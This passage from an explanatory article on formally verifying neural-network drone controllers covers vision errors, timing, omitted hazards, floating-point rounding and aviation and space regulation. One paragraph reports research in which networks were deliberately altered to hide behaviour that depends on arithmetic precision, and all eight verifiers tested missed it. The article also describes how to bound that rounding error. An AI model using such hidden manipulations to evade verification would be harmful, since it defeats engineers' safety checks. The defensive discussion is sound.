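Cameras are harder still to include, because there is no short formula for an image as a function of the drone's state. The racing drone locates the gates using a vision network that takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, or 147,456 inputs. One can replace the camera with a network that generates images, as in the braking example from the last section, but the proof then covers only generated images. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) instead works with geometric transformations of images.

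Neither approach would cover a faulty cable. In ten of the racing drone's flights, electromagnetic interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images. The drone once completed both laps with half its images corrupted, but two other flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely.

A practical compromise is to prove that the loop is safe for any estimation error below some limit, then measure how often the vision system's error stays below it. The result is partly statistical, and the measurement can be difficult. The Abu Dhabi hall had no motion-tracking system to supply the drone's true position, so Bahnam and colleagues used the estimated state to draw the gates onto the recorded images and checked how well they overlapped with the gates the vision network had found. A good overlap suggests the estimate was accurate, but it does not bound the error.

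Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, and they attribute the poor crash predictions to its lack of realistic vision errors. A model can therefore reproduce normal flight accurately and still leave out the main cause of crashes.

When a real flight fails, it may also be unclear which assumption was wrong. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a neural controller flew through a moving gap in 99.3 per cent of its training simulations but only 81 per cent of more realistic ones. The researchers counted ten real flights, two of which failed. In both failures, the gap moved within the range covered by the successful flights, and the researchers could not separate errors in the dynamics from errors in perception or the starting position.

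### Timing

Delay can destabilise a hovering quadcopter. The competition's single pendulum violates its requirement if the controller updates continuously instead of at the specified intervals.

A verifier can cover a fixed delay by storing recent controls as extra state variables, and irregular updates by letting the length of each period vary within a range. Both make the enclosures harder to compute. The racing drone's network ran 500 times a second, but its camera took 90 images a second. At top speed the drone moved about 6 cm between control updates and 31 cm between images, so a model in which every update uses a fresh image would be badly wrong.

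### A requirement that leaves out the hazard

The Abu Dhabi competition also included a race with four autonomous drones on the track at once. Bahnam and colleagues' drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it because their system could not detect other drones. A proof that the drone would pass through every gate could have been correct for an empty track and still not ruled out this collision, because its equations would not have included other drones.

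Adding collision avoidance to the requirement would mean adding at least six state variables for each other drone, three for position and three for velocity, and a limit on how it can manoeuvre. If another drone can accelerate at 20 m/s² in any direction, its position after one second is uncertain by 10 m each way, in a hall 30 m wide. With that much uncertainty, a verifier would probably have returned "unknown" or found a collision. Either result would have been useful, but getting it depended on someone including other drones in the requirement.

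### When the deployed network computes something else

Even if the physics is right, the network on board may differ slightly from the one in the proof. Most verifiers bound the network as a function of real numbers, but the processor rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps four significant decimal digits, 10,000 + 1 − 10,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the machine subtracts first. Rounding bounds inside a Taylor model cover the verifier's arithmetic but do not automatically cover the controller's.

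*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such differences can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One version classified 98 per cent of test images correctly at one precision and almost none at another. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, missed at least some of the hidden behaviour.

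These were deliberate manipulations, so they matter most when an engineer cannot trust whoever supplied the network. Rounding is unlikely to have such a large effect in an ordinary small controller, but a proof should still account for it.

Szász and colleagues point out that bounds can be valid for a deployed network if its arithmetic always runs in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is easier on a simple flight processor than on a graphics processor, which may change the order from run to run. The racing drone's control network ran on a microcontroller and its vision network on a graphics processor. Using whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic instead makes the rounding errors easier to bound.

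Finding the exact range of results over every possible order of additions is hard, but verifying a small controller may not require it. A standard result bounds the rounding error of a sum for any order of additions. For a neuron that adds 64 products whose magnitudes total 10, the error in single precision is at most about 0.00004. A verifier can add an interval of that size to the neuron's input. If somebody has hidden very large weights that normally cancel, the interval also becomes very large and the proof correctly fails.

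### Formal proofs as evidence for regulators

Aviation regulators have shown interest in formal proofs but have not settled how to use them. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page describes it as an investigation of formal methods for "learning assurance", the agency's term for evidence about how a system was trained and how it behaves. EASA says the work addressed the stability of learning algorithms and trained models. In a presentation on the project, Cofer (2023) lists formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several certification objectives.

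This is encouraging for verification, but much narrower than accepting a bound on a closed loop. A stable network can still crash the system it controls, and the project's practical example estimated the remaining useful life of equipment rather than a control command. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later project on approving machine learning, states in its executive summary that further research is needed to find efficient and practicable means of compliance.

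In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They are meant to prepare for systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). A network that flies a vehicle alone seems to go beyond assisting people or working with them. The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 was still in development when Kirov described it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026).

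In November 2024, the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) issued its *Machine learning handbook* for spacecraft. Hedegaard explains in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI* that the existing software standards did not easily accommodate machine learning. The handbook covers verification and validation, and recommends running models inside a "safety cage", in which other software limits what they can do. A proven invariant set or barrier function could help define such a cage. The handbook focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning, which includes networks that imitate optimal trajectories but not those trained by reinforcement learning, like the one that won in Abu Dhabi.

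It is unclear whether any certified product has relied on a proven bound for a neural control loop. The aviation standard is unfinished, so a manufacturer that wanted to use such a bound would probably have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what the proof covers and what flight tests must show.
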